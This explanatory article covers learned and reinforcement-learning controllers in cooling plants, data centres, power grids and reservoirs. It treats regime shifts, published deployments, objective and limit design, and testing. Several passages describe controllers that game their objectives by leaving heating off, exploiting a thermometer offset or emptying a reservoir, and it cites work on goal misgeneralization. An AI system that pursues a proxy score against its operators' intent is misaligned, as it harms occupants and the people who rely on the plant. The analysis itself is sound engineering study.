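# Learned controllers in water and power infrastructure under seasonal and regime shifts

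## What a learned controller does, and how seasons change its job

A learned controller is a program that makes control decisions using a model fitted to data, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that engineers wrote. Some buildings, data centres, power systems and waterworks now run on learned controllers or take advice from them. Each program chooses actions to maximize an objective, a numerical score such as the negative of the energy used. The operators' intent is broader and includes everything they want from the plant, even things nobody thought to write down, such as having water left in the reservoir at the end of a dry summer.

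A controller's objective can match the intent behind it for months and then diverge from it when conditions change. A regime is a period in which weather, demand and equipment behave in broadly the same way, such as a heating season or a drought. A regime shift is a change from one regime to another. Some shifts happen on schedule every year, while others are irregular, such as the onset of a heat wave hotter than anything in the training data.

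### Setpoints and supervisory control

Many large buildings cool their rooms with chilled water. Pumps push the water through coils, where it absorbs heat from the air, and then back to the chiller plant. There, a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) moves the heat into a second loop of water, which outdoor cooling towers cool by evaporation.

Such a plant has layers of control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) generally. At the bottom, each local loop controls one quantity. For example, it compares a measured temperature with a target, called a setpoint, and moves a valve until the two match. Above the local loops, supervisory control picks the setpoints and which machines run. A rule-based controller usually does this job, using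 a set of conditions and responses that engineers wrote from experience and basic physics.

Picking well is hard because reducing one machine's power use can increase another's. Making the tower water colder takes more fan power but reduces the power the chillers need. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant where two chillers together used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less than one at 800 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts). The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, put a learned controller in the supervisory role at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic.

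### The reinforcement-learning loop

Their controller used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller to choose actions that increase a numerical score over time. Every five minutes, it received an observation of 50 numbers, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, and output an action of 12 numbers, made up of setpoints and on/off commands. The reward for each step was minus the energy the plant used over the next five minutes. Training adjusts the policy, which maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward.

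A single reward is a poor guide, since buildings warm slowly and a saving at noon may cost more at three o'clock. RL therefore relies on a value function, the predicted future score of an action. In its usual form this is

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where s is the current situation, a is the action taken now, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that follow, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. The controller in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Mistakes here are easy to miss. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, found that a widely shared building simulator multiplied one discount by another and so cut the planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes, too short to prepare a building for its occupants' arrival. On the mild summer day they simulated, correcting this barely changed the cost.

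Luo and colleagues had neural networks predict average power use over a fixed window instead of discounting future power use, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand. At each step the controller sampled about 100,000 candidate actions, rejected those it predicted would break the plant's limits, and normally chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted power use, after penalizing actions on which the networks disagreed. On occasional steps it explored, and disagreement did not count against an action.

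A learned controller needs data to train on, and the old controller's logs are the easiest to get. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of logs, during which the old rules had held many settings constant. Networks trained on them often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, without taking the actions into account. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in hotel data in *From Data to Valves*. For some units, a model built from the logs associated open cooling valves with hot rooms, which reflects how the old controller operated rather than the effect of opening a valve. Their second version learns nightly from recorded sequences of actions and outcomes, without a simulator. So far it has run only in shadow operation, where the system logs its proposals but never carries them out.

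A controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator without putting anyone at risk, but it also learns from the simulator's errors. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem: train the policy across many different simulated buildings, and limit it to small adjustments of a thermostat setpoint within a safe range. Training on the live plant avoids simulator errors but is slow. Luo and colleagues collected around 300 samples a day and retrained daily on all the data they had collected. A live plant also provides data from only one season at a time, so a controller that starts learning in April has no data from August.

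The main engineering alternative to RL is model predictive control (MPC), which uses an explicit model of the plant to plan ahead, carries out only the first step, then replans. RL does most of its computing in advance. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated house with a heat pump, one decision took 22 microseconds with RL and about four seconds with MPC, both quick enough for a 15-minute control step. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of MPC and RL as nearly complementary, because MPC needs little data and can guarantee that limits are kept to the extent that its model is accurate, while RL can run without a model once deployed but needs a lot of data and is hard to make safe. A rule-based controller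 needs neither data nor a solver, and an engineer can read it, but it works well only in conditions its designers foresaw.

Published comparisons disagree about which method wins. According to Liebeskind and colleagues' summary, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reported that in an occupied house MPC saved 18.1% of energy and RL with a learned model saved 20.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. In Liebeskind and colleagues' own simulation, the methods' energy use differed by at most 2% when all of them used the same heavy comfort penalty, whereas changing how the objective treated comfort moved energy use by 7 to 33%. This result comes from only one simulated house, but it suggests that an operator should consider the objective before the algorithm.

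### What changes when conditions change

Six kinds of change matter to a plant, and they show up in different places, so knowing only that the season has changed is too vague to act on.

| What changes | Example | Where a trace appears |
|---|---|---|
| Weather inputs | A heat wave takes outdoor temperatures past the training range | Outdoor sensors |
| Demand | A building fills with people, and its cooling load rises at the same outdoor temperature | Load meter |
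| Equipment response | Scale and biofilm foul a chiller's heat exchanger over months; cleaning restores its efficiency at once | Energy used per unit of cooling |
| Sensors | A chiller's thermometer drifts until a technician recalibrates it | Disagreement between two sensors on the same water |
| Operating mode | In cold weather a plant switches off its compressors and cools passively ("free cooling") | Equipment status |
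| What people want | In a drought, a water authority stops prizing hydropower from a reservoir and starts prizing stored water | Nowhere, unless someone rewrites the objective |

Luo and colleagues describe the changes in demand, equipment, sensors and mode from experience with chiller plants. The reservoir is a hypothetical example. Demand changes similarly in power systems, where an unusual holiday or a cold snap can make load forecasts inaccurate for a grid operator such as PJM in the eastern United States.

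Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts more formally, by which part of the loop changes: the starting state, the sensing, the execution of the policy, the plant's response, or the reward. They also distinguish changes between training and deployment from changes during operation. In their experiments and the benchmarks they review, the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, so a controller that copes with new weather may still fail when a thermometer drifts. None of the studies they selected for mapping tests a change in sensing or in policy execution, although both occur in chiller plants. Luo and colleagues plot a jump in sensor readings after a recalibration, and during the live experiment engineers repeatedly revised the software that passes the controller's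 actions to the equipment.

On this definition, a process that follows a fixed rule has not shifted just because its state changes from day to day. An ordinary winter is arguably a large shift for a controller with three months of data but not for one with ten years. The last row of the table is also unusual in a way the formal scheme can hide. If the operators change what they want and nobody edits the reward, every part of the loop stays the same, so a monitor that looks for unusual data will find none.

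### Two different failures

A controller can fail in a new regime by getting worse at its objective. In *ADAPT*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models of a simulated office on summer data and tested their predictions in winter, and vice versa. From summer to winter, the room-temperature error (root-mean-square error relative to the mean) was 43% and 45% for two purely data-driven models, 16% for a third kind of model, and 12% for that third model with a heat-balance equation added to its training. From winter to summer, the errors were 34%, 38%, 10% and 7%, in the same order. These figures compare methods after the change of season, so they don't show how much any one method worsened, and they measure prediction, which is only one part of control. There is some field evidence that built-in physics helps. In the *Comparative Field Deployment* house, some fitted parameters drifted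 to physically unrealistic values, but the thermal equations around them kept the RL controller from behaving erratically.

Poor results in one month do not prove that a controller has got worse, because the month may be hard for any controller. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) reports how often a simulated building exceeded 27°C under two learned controllers. Under the weaker one, the rate was zero from December to February, 9.3% in May, 2.2% in August and 8.9% in September. Under the better one, it was 3.3% in May and 0.2% in August, so much of the overheating in those months was avoidable. The better controller's rate was still 7.2% in September, when the weather may explain more of the overheating. Distinguishing a worse controller from a harder month requires a baseline, an estimate of what the old controller would have done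 in the same conditions.

In the other kind of failure, the controller scores well on its objective, but the objective doesn't match what was intended. Ali and colleagues gave no bonus for low consumption because the controller could then have earned reward by keeping a valve closed while comfort collapsed. In Liebeskind and colleagues' heated house, the objective combined energy use with a weighted comfort penalty, and below a certain weight the controller scored best by leaving the heating off. That produced 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour), compared with 59 under the conventional controller. A suitable weight is also hard to borrow from other work because, according to *PIRS* (2026), most published HVAC reward formulas rarely transfer across building types or climates.

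A controller's behaviour alone may not show which failure has occurred. In a toy exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a simulated agent walks into a pit under two different rewards. When the pit's reward is +5, entering it is a bad choice that the agent hasn't trained enough to avoid. When the reward is +20, entering the pit scores best, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. More training would help in the first case but reinforce the behaviour in the second.

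A learned controller can also keep its skill in new conditions but pursue a goal other than its training reward, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) argues that this can happen even when the specification is correct. Luo and colleagues' controller learned that colder tower water often lowered total power. A policy that had in effect learned to make the tower water cold would look identical until a season when the fans used more extra power than the chillers saved. The check for lost performance would catch this because the policy's score would fall, but the repair would need data from conditions where colder water does not lower total power.

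### A worked example

This example uses an office building with invented, round figures. People and equipment give off 40 kW of heat, and 10 kW passes through the walls for each degree difference between indoors and outdoors. Without cooling, the building settles at 4°C above the outdoor temperature. Each 10 kW of heat that the cooling plant removes lowers the indoor temperature by 1°C. The plant normally removes 4 kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity it uses. Occupants accept indoor temperatures up to 25°C, and temperatures hold steady all day.

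The rule-based controller keeps the rooms at 22°C. Learned controller A's objective counts only energy use, and it has learned to run the plant at its lowest setting, which removes 10 kW of heat. Learned controller B must keep to the 25°C limit, but it learned in mild weather and chooses a poor combination of chillers in hot weather, so each kilowatt-hour of electricity removes only 2.5 kWh of heat.

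| Day (outdoor temperature) | Controller | Heat removed | Electricity | Indoors | Kelvin-hours above 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (20°C) | Rule-based | 20 kW | 120 kWh | 22°C | 0 |
| Mild (20°C) | Learned A | 10 kW | 60 kWh | 23°C | 0 |
| Heat wave (30°C) | Rule-based | 120 kW | 720 kWh | 22°C | 0 |
| Heat wave (30°C) | Learned A | 10 kW | 60 kWh | 33°C | 192 |
| Heat wave (30°C) | Learned B | 100 kW | 960 kWh | 24°C | 0 |

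On the mild day, A halves electricity use without bothering anyone. In the heat wave, its apparent saving rises to 92%, but the rooms reach 33°C. This failure is immediately visible in the room temperatures but not in the electricity use, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. With B, the room temperatures look fine, and the failure shows only when its electricity use is compared with the 720 kWh baseline for the same day, since any controller uses more in a heat wave.

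A comfort penalty helps A only if it is large enough. Suppose the score is minus (electricity + w × kelvin-hours above 25°C). In the heat wave, each further degree of cooling uses 60 kWh over the day and avoids 24 kelvin-hours, so more cooling raises the score only when w exceeds 60/24, or 2.5. At w = 2 the lowest setting still scores best, at −444 against −540 for holding the rooms at exactly 25°C. On the mild day the lowest setting scores best at every w ≥ 0, so mild-weather data cannot show whether w is large enough.

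Li and Zhang's simulation of a Californian office resembles the mild half of this example, but with heating setpoints instead of cooling setpoints. On a July day of 15 to 20°C, holding the lowest permitted setpoints cost $35.51, compared with $41.27 for the building's usual schedule, and caused no comfort violations. For RL controllers that began training on the usual schedule's records, cutting the comfort weight from the default 0.2 to 0.05 changed the cost by no more than 1% and caused no violations. Li and Zhang attribute much of this similarity to the shared records. They expect a colder climate to require active heating and move the best policy away from the lowest setpoints.

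## Where learned control is in use and how much it may decide

The harm a learned controller can do in an unfamiliar season depends partly on what checks its output must pass before reaching the equipment. Learned controller A in the office example let the rooms reach 33°C because its setting went straight to the plant. If it had only recommended that setting, someone could have rejected it.

Published deployments give models roughly four levels of authority. At the lowest level, a model only forecasts, and people or conventional software decide how to respond. At the second, an advisory model proposes an action, which a person carries out or ignores. At the third, a model chooses setpoints within limits and passes them to conventional controllers, which move the valves and fans. At the highest, direct operation, the model sets the fan speed or valve position. A model in shadow operation,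 as in Ali and colleagues' hotel system, has no authority.

Some uses don't fit this scale. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe RL that tunes a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. PID controllers are the standard device for local loops, and they adjust a valve or fan according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Three numbers called gains set how strongly the controller responds to each of these. A model that tunes the gains doesn't move the valve directly, but it changes how the valve responds to every error.

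*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that studies of forecasting models usually report accuracy but do not measure the resulting energy savings, which depend on someone acting on the forecasts. Forecasting methods can also be given more control over time. The review reports that neural networks that predicted a data centre's efficiency were first used to guide its configuration, and that comparable methods later tuned cooling setpoints at very large sites.

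Generative AI tools in control rooms, such as the California grid operator's outage-management tool, handle documents rather than equipment. They can mislead someone who relies on their text, but unlike learned controllers, they don't choose setpoints that could be wrong when the weather changes.

### Advice that people carry out

DeepThermal advises the operators of coal-fired power stations and has been used at four Chinese plants: Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021). To burn coal efficiently, operators must adjust 70 to 100 main settings, such as the air valves at each point where powdered coal enters the burner, and they rely heavily on experience to do so. DeepThermal shows a recommended value beneath the current value of each setting, in red if the two are far apart and in yellow if the gap is moderate. The operator then decides whether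 to make the change.

The developers could not train a policy by trial and error on a working boiler, so they used offline RL, which learns only from existing records. They took one to two years of records from each plant and left out older ones because the equipment had since changed. They trained a neural network on these records to simulate combustion, then trained the policy on a mixture of real and simulated records.

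Because the simulator is least reliable in situations that the records barely cover, the team applied two filters:

1. They added small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discarded predictions that swung widely in response.
2. They checked how common each remaining situation and action was in the real records, and reduced the reward for the rare ones.

Together, the filters let the policy depart from the operators' usual practice where the simulator is steady, but penalize it for going far from the records.

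The evidence that the advice helps is weak. Operators followed the recommendations in tests lasting from one to about two hours, and combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value, depending on the test. The team estimates that a gain of half a point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests had no comparison period in which operators kept to their own settings, and efficiency that only fluctuated around a fixed average would also peak above its starting value.

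The dated tests also cover only one season. They all took place between 17 and 22 July 2020, but outdoor temperature and coal chemistry both affect combustion. Zhan and colleagues designed the system to be retrained every few months, mainly because equipment wears.

Grid Mind is a voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a research institute in San Jose that worked with State Grid's power company in Jiangsu, eastern China. Grid operators must keep the voltage at every substation within a narrow band. One way is to change generators' voltage setpoints, but each change also affects voltages and energy losses elsewhere on the network.

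The project began in simulation. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported promising results from tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard 14-node test grid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) later examined that experiment and found the task much easier than it looked. Voltages never fell too low, even at the highest load, and the standard starting case had three generators set too high. The agent had learned two sets of setpoints that worked for every scenario, so the large number of scenarios was weak evidence that it could handle conditions requiring different responses.

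The Jiangsu version used data from a real network. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that the team installed in the power company's control centre in November 2019. Every five minutes, it took a snapshot of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang and produced voltage setpoints for 12 generators at five power plants. It was meant to reduce transmission losses while keeping voltages between 97% and 107% of nominal and lines within their ratings.

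The results cover 7,249 snapshots from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. The prototype produced valid settings in 99.41% of cases and reduced losses by 3.6% on average. Of 1,019 snapshots with a voltage outside the band, it fully corrected 1,014. These figures appear to be effects calculated by the operators' power-flow program rather than measurements taken after generators had changed. If the 99.41% applies to all the snapshots, about 43 had no valid setting, or roughly one a day, which is good for a tool that advises operators but worrying for a controller that nobody checks.

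The test is also weak evidence about other seasons. Diao and colleagues made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them and held out 20% for testing, so copies of the same snapshot could appear in both the training and test sets. Even without the copies, a snapshot closely resembles the one taken five minutes earlier. They retrained the agents twice a week, which may help with gradual change, but a summer peak would still have been outside the agents' training data.

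Grid Mind's developers wanted it to gain authority in stages. In the slides *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a supervisor verifies each suggested action before anyone carries it out. Shi and Wang describe the system as an assistant to operators in the medium term and as the core of an operating "robot" in the long term. By December 2020, a pilot was under way in which agents would control voltage in a small zone by switching capacitors and reactors (devices that raise and lower voltage) without waiting for approval.

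Some of the same researchers also had doubts about RL. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed problems with the choice of RL algorithm, the representation of the grid and the design of the reward. They proposed training a neural network to copy effective actions directly instead of using RL, and reported that this generalized well with much less training. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark paper, concludes that existing RL methods still struggle with the dynamics, uncertainty and hard physical limits of real grids. The benchmark's designers include staff from the grid operators RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany).

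Google's data-centre cooling system also began by making recommendations to staff. DeepMind (2016) reported that machine learning cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test, which reduced overhead (the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers need) by 15%. DeepMind's chart shows overhead falling sharply when staff turned the system on and rising again as soon as they turned it off. This on-off comparison is better evidence than a rise during one afternoon at a power station, but a single cycle cannot cover a year's weather.

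*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

### Setpoints and commands within limits

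By August 2018 the successor system was controlling cooling directly in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different actions would produce. The software discards low-confidence actions, checks the rest against limits that the operators wrote, and sends the best one to the data centre. Gamble and Gao call this direct control, although the local control system can reject the action after checking it against a separate set of limits.

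The system has eight safeguards, including the confidence estimate and the double check. Software monitors the plant continuously. If the AI breaches a limit, the software moves the plant smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software stays in constant communication with the site. Operators can override any action or leave AI control at any time, and the conventional rules then take over. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range at first, giving up some savings for reliability.

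Gamble and Gao report that the saving in electricity per ton of cooling, compared with performance before AI control, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But their chart runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so the weather changed along with the data. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, a technique that may save little in summer. The chart's trailing twelve-month figure smooths out the seasons, but nine months of AI control don't cover a full year. Gamble and Gao don't explain whether the baseline allows for weather, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

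It is also unclear whether Google's system uses RL, though it is a learned controller either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. The survey does count the chiller trials by Luo and colleagues as confirmed RL. Those trials saved about 9% and 13% and ran for about three months per site in the shoulder season, between summer and winter.

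Meta's RL controller has much narrower authority and sets only how much air to supply. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that most of the company's data centres cool their servers with outside air. Equipment on the upper floor filters the air and mists it with water if it is too hot or dry, and fans push it down to the servers. Conventional control loops keep the supply air between 18 and 30°C and its relative humidity between 13% and 80%. The old system calculated the airflow setpoint from a few inputs with simple, roughly linear logic.

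Supplying less air saves fan power and, in hot or dry weather, water. But too little air can let hot exhaust leak back to the servers' intakes. The controller is therefore trained to keep the temperature rise in the cold aisle (the corridor that feeds air to the servers) below a threshold, or to keep the air pressure there higher than on the exhaust side.

To train the policy, Meta started from real past situations, tried many airflows in a physics-based simulator of the building, and kept the best as examples for the policy to learn from. The simulator can also generate weather and server loads that a site has never had, such as August conditions for a policy that starts in April, though the site has no records yet to check them against.

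Since 2021, Meta's learned policy has controlled airflow directly in a pilot in one data-centre region, where it reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta's charts show temperatures staying within limits, but they compare the old and new setpoints over only one week. They also show that the airflow saving varies with the temperature of the supply air, so a published average across "various weather conditions" could hide a season in which the policy saves little.

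### Direct operation of fans and valves

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave a policy more direct control. They used it in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. The servers run a large video-sharing website, and each room has 10 or 11 cooling units that blow air past pipes of cold water. The policy sets each unit's fan speed and valve opening every five minutes, in place of the PID controllers that normally do so.

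Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10% slower cuts its power by 27%. The policy generally slows the fans and opens the water valves slightly wider. It also adjusts the units together, whereas each PID controller responds only to its own sensors.

The training data were 15 and 20 months of five-minute records from the two rooms. They covered every season but included limited variation in fan speeds, because the old controllers often held them almost constant. To make up for this, the team built the room's layout into the model by linking each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it. They also required the model's forward and backward predictions in time to agree, on the grounds that the underlying physical laws are the same in both directions.

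Zhan and colleagues used no simulator. They argue that accurate simulators are too costly and impractical for data centres, and that RL methods trained in simulation have had hardly any success in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, at least for a single setpoint.

The data centre's operator widened the policy's authority gradually, letting it control four units per room, then six, then all of them. PID controllers ran any remaining units. The software averages the policy's latest five outputs before sending a command, so one strange output has only a fifth of its full effect, but the system also responds more slowly to a real change. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the team observed no breach of the temperature limits. The team did not run rival methods in the live rooms because those methods lacked strong safety assurance. On a test rig with 22 servers, two of them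 saved energy but let the air get too warm.

The reported savings of 14–21% apply only to the cooling units inside the rooms, not to the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. Under PID control, these units used about 4.4% as much electricity as the servers in one room and 6.0% in the other. In the best runs, the shares fell to 3.4% and 4.9%, a saving equal to about 1% of the servers' electricity use. Opening the valves wider could also have shifted some of the work to the chillers. The team found no noticeable change in water temperature or chilled-water pump speed after the policy took over, but it did not report the chillers' electricity use.

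The best runs took place in late October and November, but the PID figures used to calculate those percentages come from early May. A fairer comparison used four units in one room, with the policy running from 17 June to 1 July and the PID controllers from 2 to 16 July. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, but the comparison covered only part of the summer.

### Running times, seasons and status in 2026

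None of the five systems in the table operates a dam gate or a water-treatment plant, so the table provides no evidence about learned control at dams or waterworks.

| System and authority | What it controls | Who can override it | How long it ran | Seasons covered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThermal: advice | Combustion settings at four coal plants | Operators, who make every change | Tests of one to about two hours | Dated tests all in July | Not established; in place at four plants in 2021 |
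| Grid Mind: advice | Voltage setpoints of 12 generators | A supervisor, in the developers' design | Six weeks of results | One winter | Not established; pilot without prior approval under way in December 2020 |
| Google cooling: advice in 2016, control within limits by 2018 | Data-centre cooling plant | Operators at any time; the local control system can also refuse commands | Nine months of control charted by mid-2018 | Autumn to early summer | Not established |
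| Meta cooling: one setpoint | Supply airflow | Not described | Pilot from 2021, with results published in 2024 | Several years, with no results by season | Not established; wider rollout under way in 2024 |
| Offline RL cooling: direct operation | Fans and water valves in two server rooms | The data centre's operator chose how many units it could control; no override procedure described | More than 2,000 hours in 2024; long test of 14 days | Dated runs from May to November | Not established |

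A system described as "not established" may still be running. Companies have little reason to announce that a cooling controller is still working, and perhaps less reason to announce that they have withdrawn one.

Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, its current page on data-centre sustainability, does not mention learned control of cooling, but this does not settle whether Google still uses it. The page reports that in 2025 the company's data centres used 9% as much energy on overhead as on computing. At that level, cutting all overhead by another 30% would reduce total electricity use by only about 2.5%, so Google may now have more important things to advertise than a cooling controller.

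In 2024, Meta planned to extend its method to existing data centres and to use it from the design stage in new ones built for AI. Zhan and colleagues are building an industrial AI start-up and invite applications on their project page, but they do not say there whether their policy still runs in the two server rooms.

The override column is incomplete because Google described in detail how its operators could take back control, but neither Meta nor the server-room team published a procedure for doing so. Both probably have one, since the server rooms kept PID controllers in use alongside the policy and Meta had a conventional way to choose its airflow setpoint before it used a learned one. An operator copying either system would still have to work out its own override procedure.

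## Writing the objective and the limits

Before a learned controller goes live, someone has to turn what the operators want into a score and a list of limits. Facility managers can usually tell by looking at a plant whether something is wrong, but those who worked with Luo and colleagues had never had to list every limit in advance, let alone in a form a program could use. The team's account of its two chiller plants is unusually useful because it describes problems with the limits as well as the savings.

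### One score and 83 limits

The objective counted only energy, so anything else the managers cared about had to become a limit. After many discussions with Trane and the managers, the team had 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations, meaning later sensor readings. The controller looks for the policy that

maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y at every step t

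and c(sₜ, …, sₜ₊ₖ) ≤ u

where rₜ is minus the energy used in step t, aₜ is the action, x and y are its lowest and highest permitted values, and sₜ is the set of sensor readings. The function c picks one number out of the readings over the next k steps, such as the highest temperature of the supply water, and u is the limit on that number.

The program can check an action limit before it sends a command. At one site, each chiller's water setpoint had to lie between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). A limit on a reading, such as keeping the supply water below 45°F, is harder to check in advance because the reading depends on how the plant and the weather behave afterward. Some of these limits were also complicated. One capped a temperature at the result of a nested formula with six inputs, some of them sensor readings and others values that the managers chose and sometimes changed.

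To predict the readings, the team trained ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network predicts energy use and, for each of the 24 limits, the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, the controller rejects an action if

μ + ασ > u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and α sets the level of caution. The team used α = 1. Suppose the average prediction is 44.6°F and the limit is 45°F. If σ is 0.2°F, the total is 44.8°F and the action passes. If σ is 0.6°F, the total is 45.2°F and the controller rejects it.

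A margin of one standard deviation is thin, because an action at its edge would still break the limit about one time in six if the prediction errors were normally distributed with that spread. In the field, the controller stayed within its limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

In a new season, the margin grows only if the networks' predictions differ. They often will, because no data from that season constrains them. But the networks were all trained on the same records, so they can also make the same error. In that case σ is small, the margin stays small, and the controller accepts a bad action.

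### Limits that contradict each other

On some control steps, the AI controller produced no action because its filters had removed every candidate. The team traced this to conflicting limits and fixed them with Trane. Whenever the controller produced no action, the plant went back to its rule-based controller until someone at Trane switched AI control back on. The same happened if the AI controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if either company was uncomfortable with its recommendations and switched it off.

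Conflicts like this can stay hidden until the weather changes. Suppose a cooling tower has two limits. The first caps the tower's water at 25°C to protect the chillers. The second requires a setpoint at least 3°C above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach), because the tower can't get much closer than that. In April, with a wet-bulb temperature of 12°C, any setpoint from 15 to 25°C satisfies both limits, so replaying the whole month would not reveal a conflict. On a humid August afternoon with a wet-bulb temperature of 23°C, the second limit requires a setpoint of at least 26°C, which violates the first.

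Other limits were too tight. The team regularly compared the learned controller's choices with those of the old rules, and found several cases where the learned controller would have taken the same action as the rules if its limits had allowed it. Some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team and Trane relaxed these limits. If the old controller has been breaking a limit for years and nobody has complained, the limit probably doesn't describe what anyone wants, but the managers should confirm that before anyone loosens it.

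Two decisions, how many chillers to run and the order in which they take turns, had effects that lasted longer than the 15 minutes the networks could predict. Chillers must not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller would have to predict whether the rest could carry the load for that long. The team wrote rules for the number of chillers, excluded their order from the controller because it changes only every few weeks, and left the other settings to the learned model.

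A limit on the water setpoint is incomplete unless it names the operating mode. Free cooling, which runs with the compressors off, has different settings and limits from mechanical cooling. At one site, the lowest permitted water setpoint was 40°F in mechanical cooling but 42°F in free cooling. The controller decided when to switch modes. It always output settings for both, and the plant ignored those for the inactive mode.

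A limit should also name the sensor used to check it. In one case, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but the chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at exactly 45°F by the supply thermometer. This saved energy without breaking the limit. But if a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would produce water 2°F too warm until the model adapted.

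### Testing the model and then the plant

Networks trained on the old controller's logs often made predictions that didn't depend on the actions, and the usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal this. So Luo and colleagues wrote unit tests for the value function, similar to the small checks programmers write for software.

Each test changes one action in a real situation and leaves everything else alone. The change might be raising a chiller's setpoint from 42°F by half a degree, or switching from two chillers to one. The test then compares the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers and past data suggest. The team collected a few dozen such comparisons, scaled the errors to make them comparable, and averaged them into one score. That score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

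Based on the tests, the team kept only 50 of 176 available readings as inputs, even though this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. It also stopped training on the old controller's logs, which held about ten times as much data, because the model couldn't use them to separate the effect of the condenser-water pumps from everything else. The drawback is that the discarded logs may have covered seasonal weather that the new data did not.

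The tests also depend on the season. For example, whether a second chiller saves energy depends on the load, so a test written from spring data could reject a model that is correct for August. Each relationship needs a test in every regime where the plant will run.

In the live trials, each plant alternated daily between the learned controller and the old rules. The team discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. This removes much of the effect of weather but raises statistical questions. The learned controller saved about 9% of energy at the university campus and 13% at the mixed-use building, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. Trane had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the saving compared with an average plant might be larger.

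The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, although the learned controller still beat the rule-based one. The team attributes this to equipment running near full capacity, which leaves the controller fewer options. At the site with a published breakdown, savings also grew between 19 July and 1 November 2021. More training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather could explain the growth, and the trial can't separate their effects.

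The trials lasted only three months. Luo and colleagues argue that the varied weather of the shoulder season gives more confidence that the controller would work all year, and it does give some. But a chiller plant uses the most energy in hot weather at high load, where the percentage savings were smallest, so neither 9% nor 13% is a safe estimate of savings over a whole year.

### Water left at the end of the plan

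A short planning window does limited harm in a chiller plant, which carries little over from one season to the next, but it can do more harm in a reservoir, where water released in September is no longer available in January.

Suppose a hydropower reservoir holds 60 units of water on 1 September, and each unit generates one unit of electricity. Electricity sells for 40 per unit now and is expected to sell for 70 in January. No rain falls in between. If the objective counts only revenue up to 30 September, releasing everything scores 60 × 40 = 2,400 and keeping everything scores zero. The best policy under this objective is to empty the reservoir, even if there are no errors in the data or the training.

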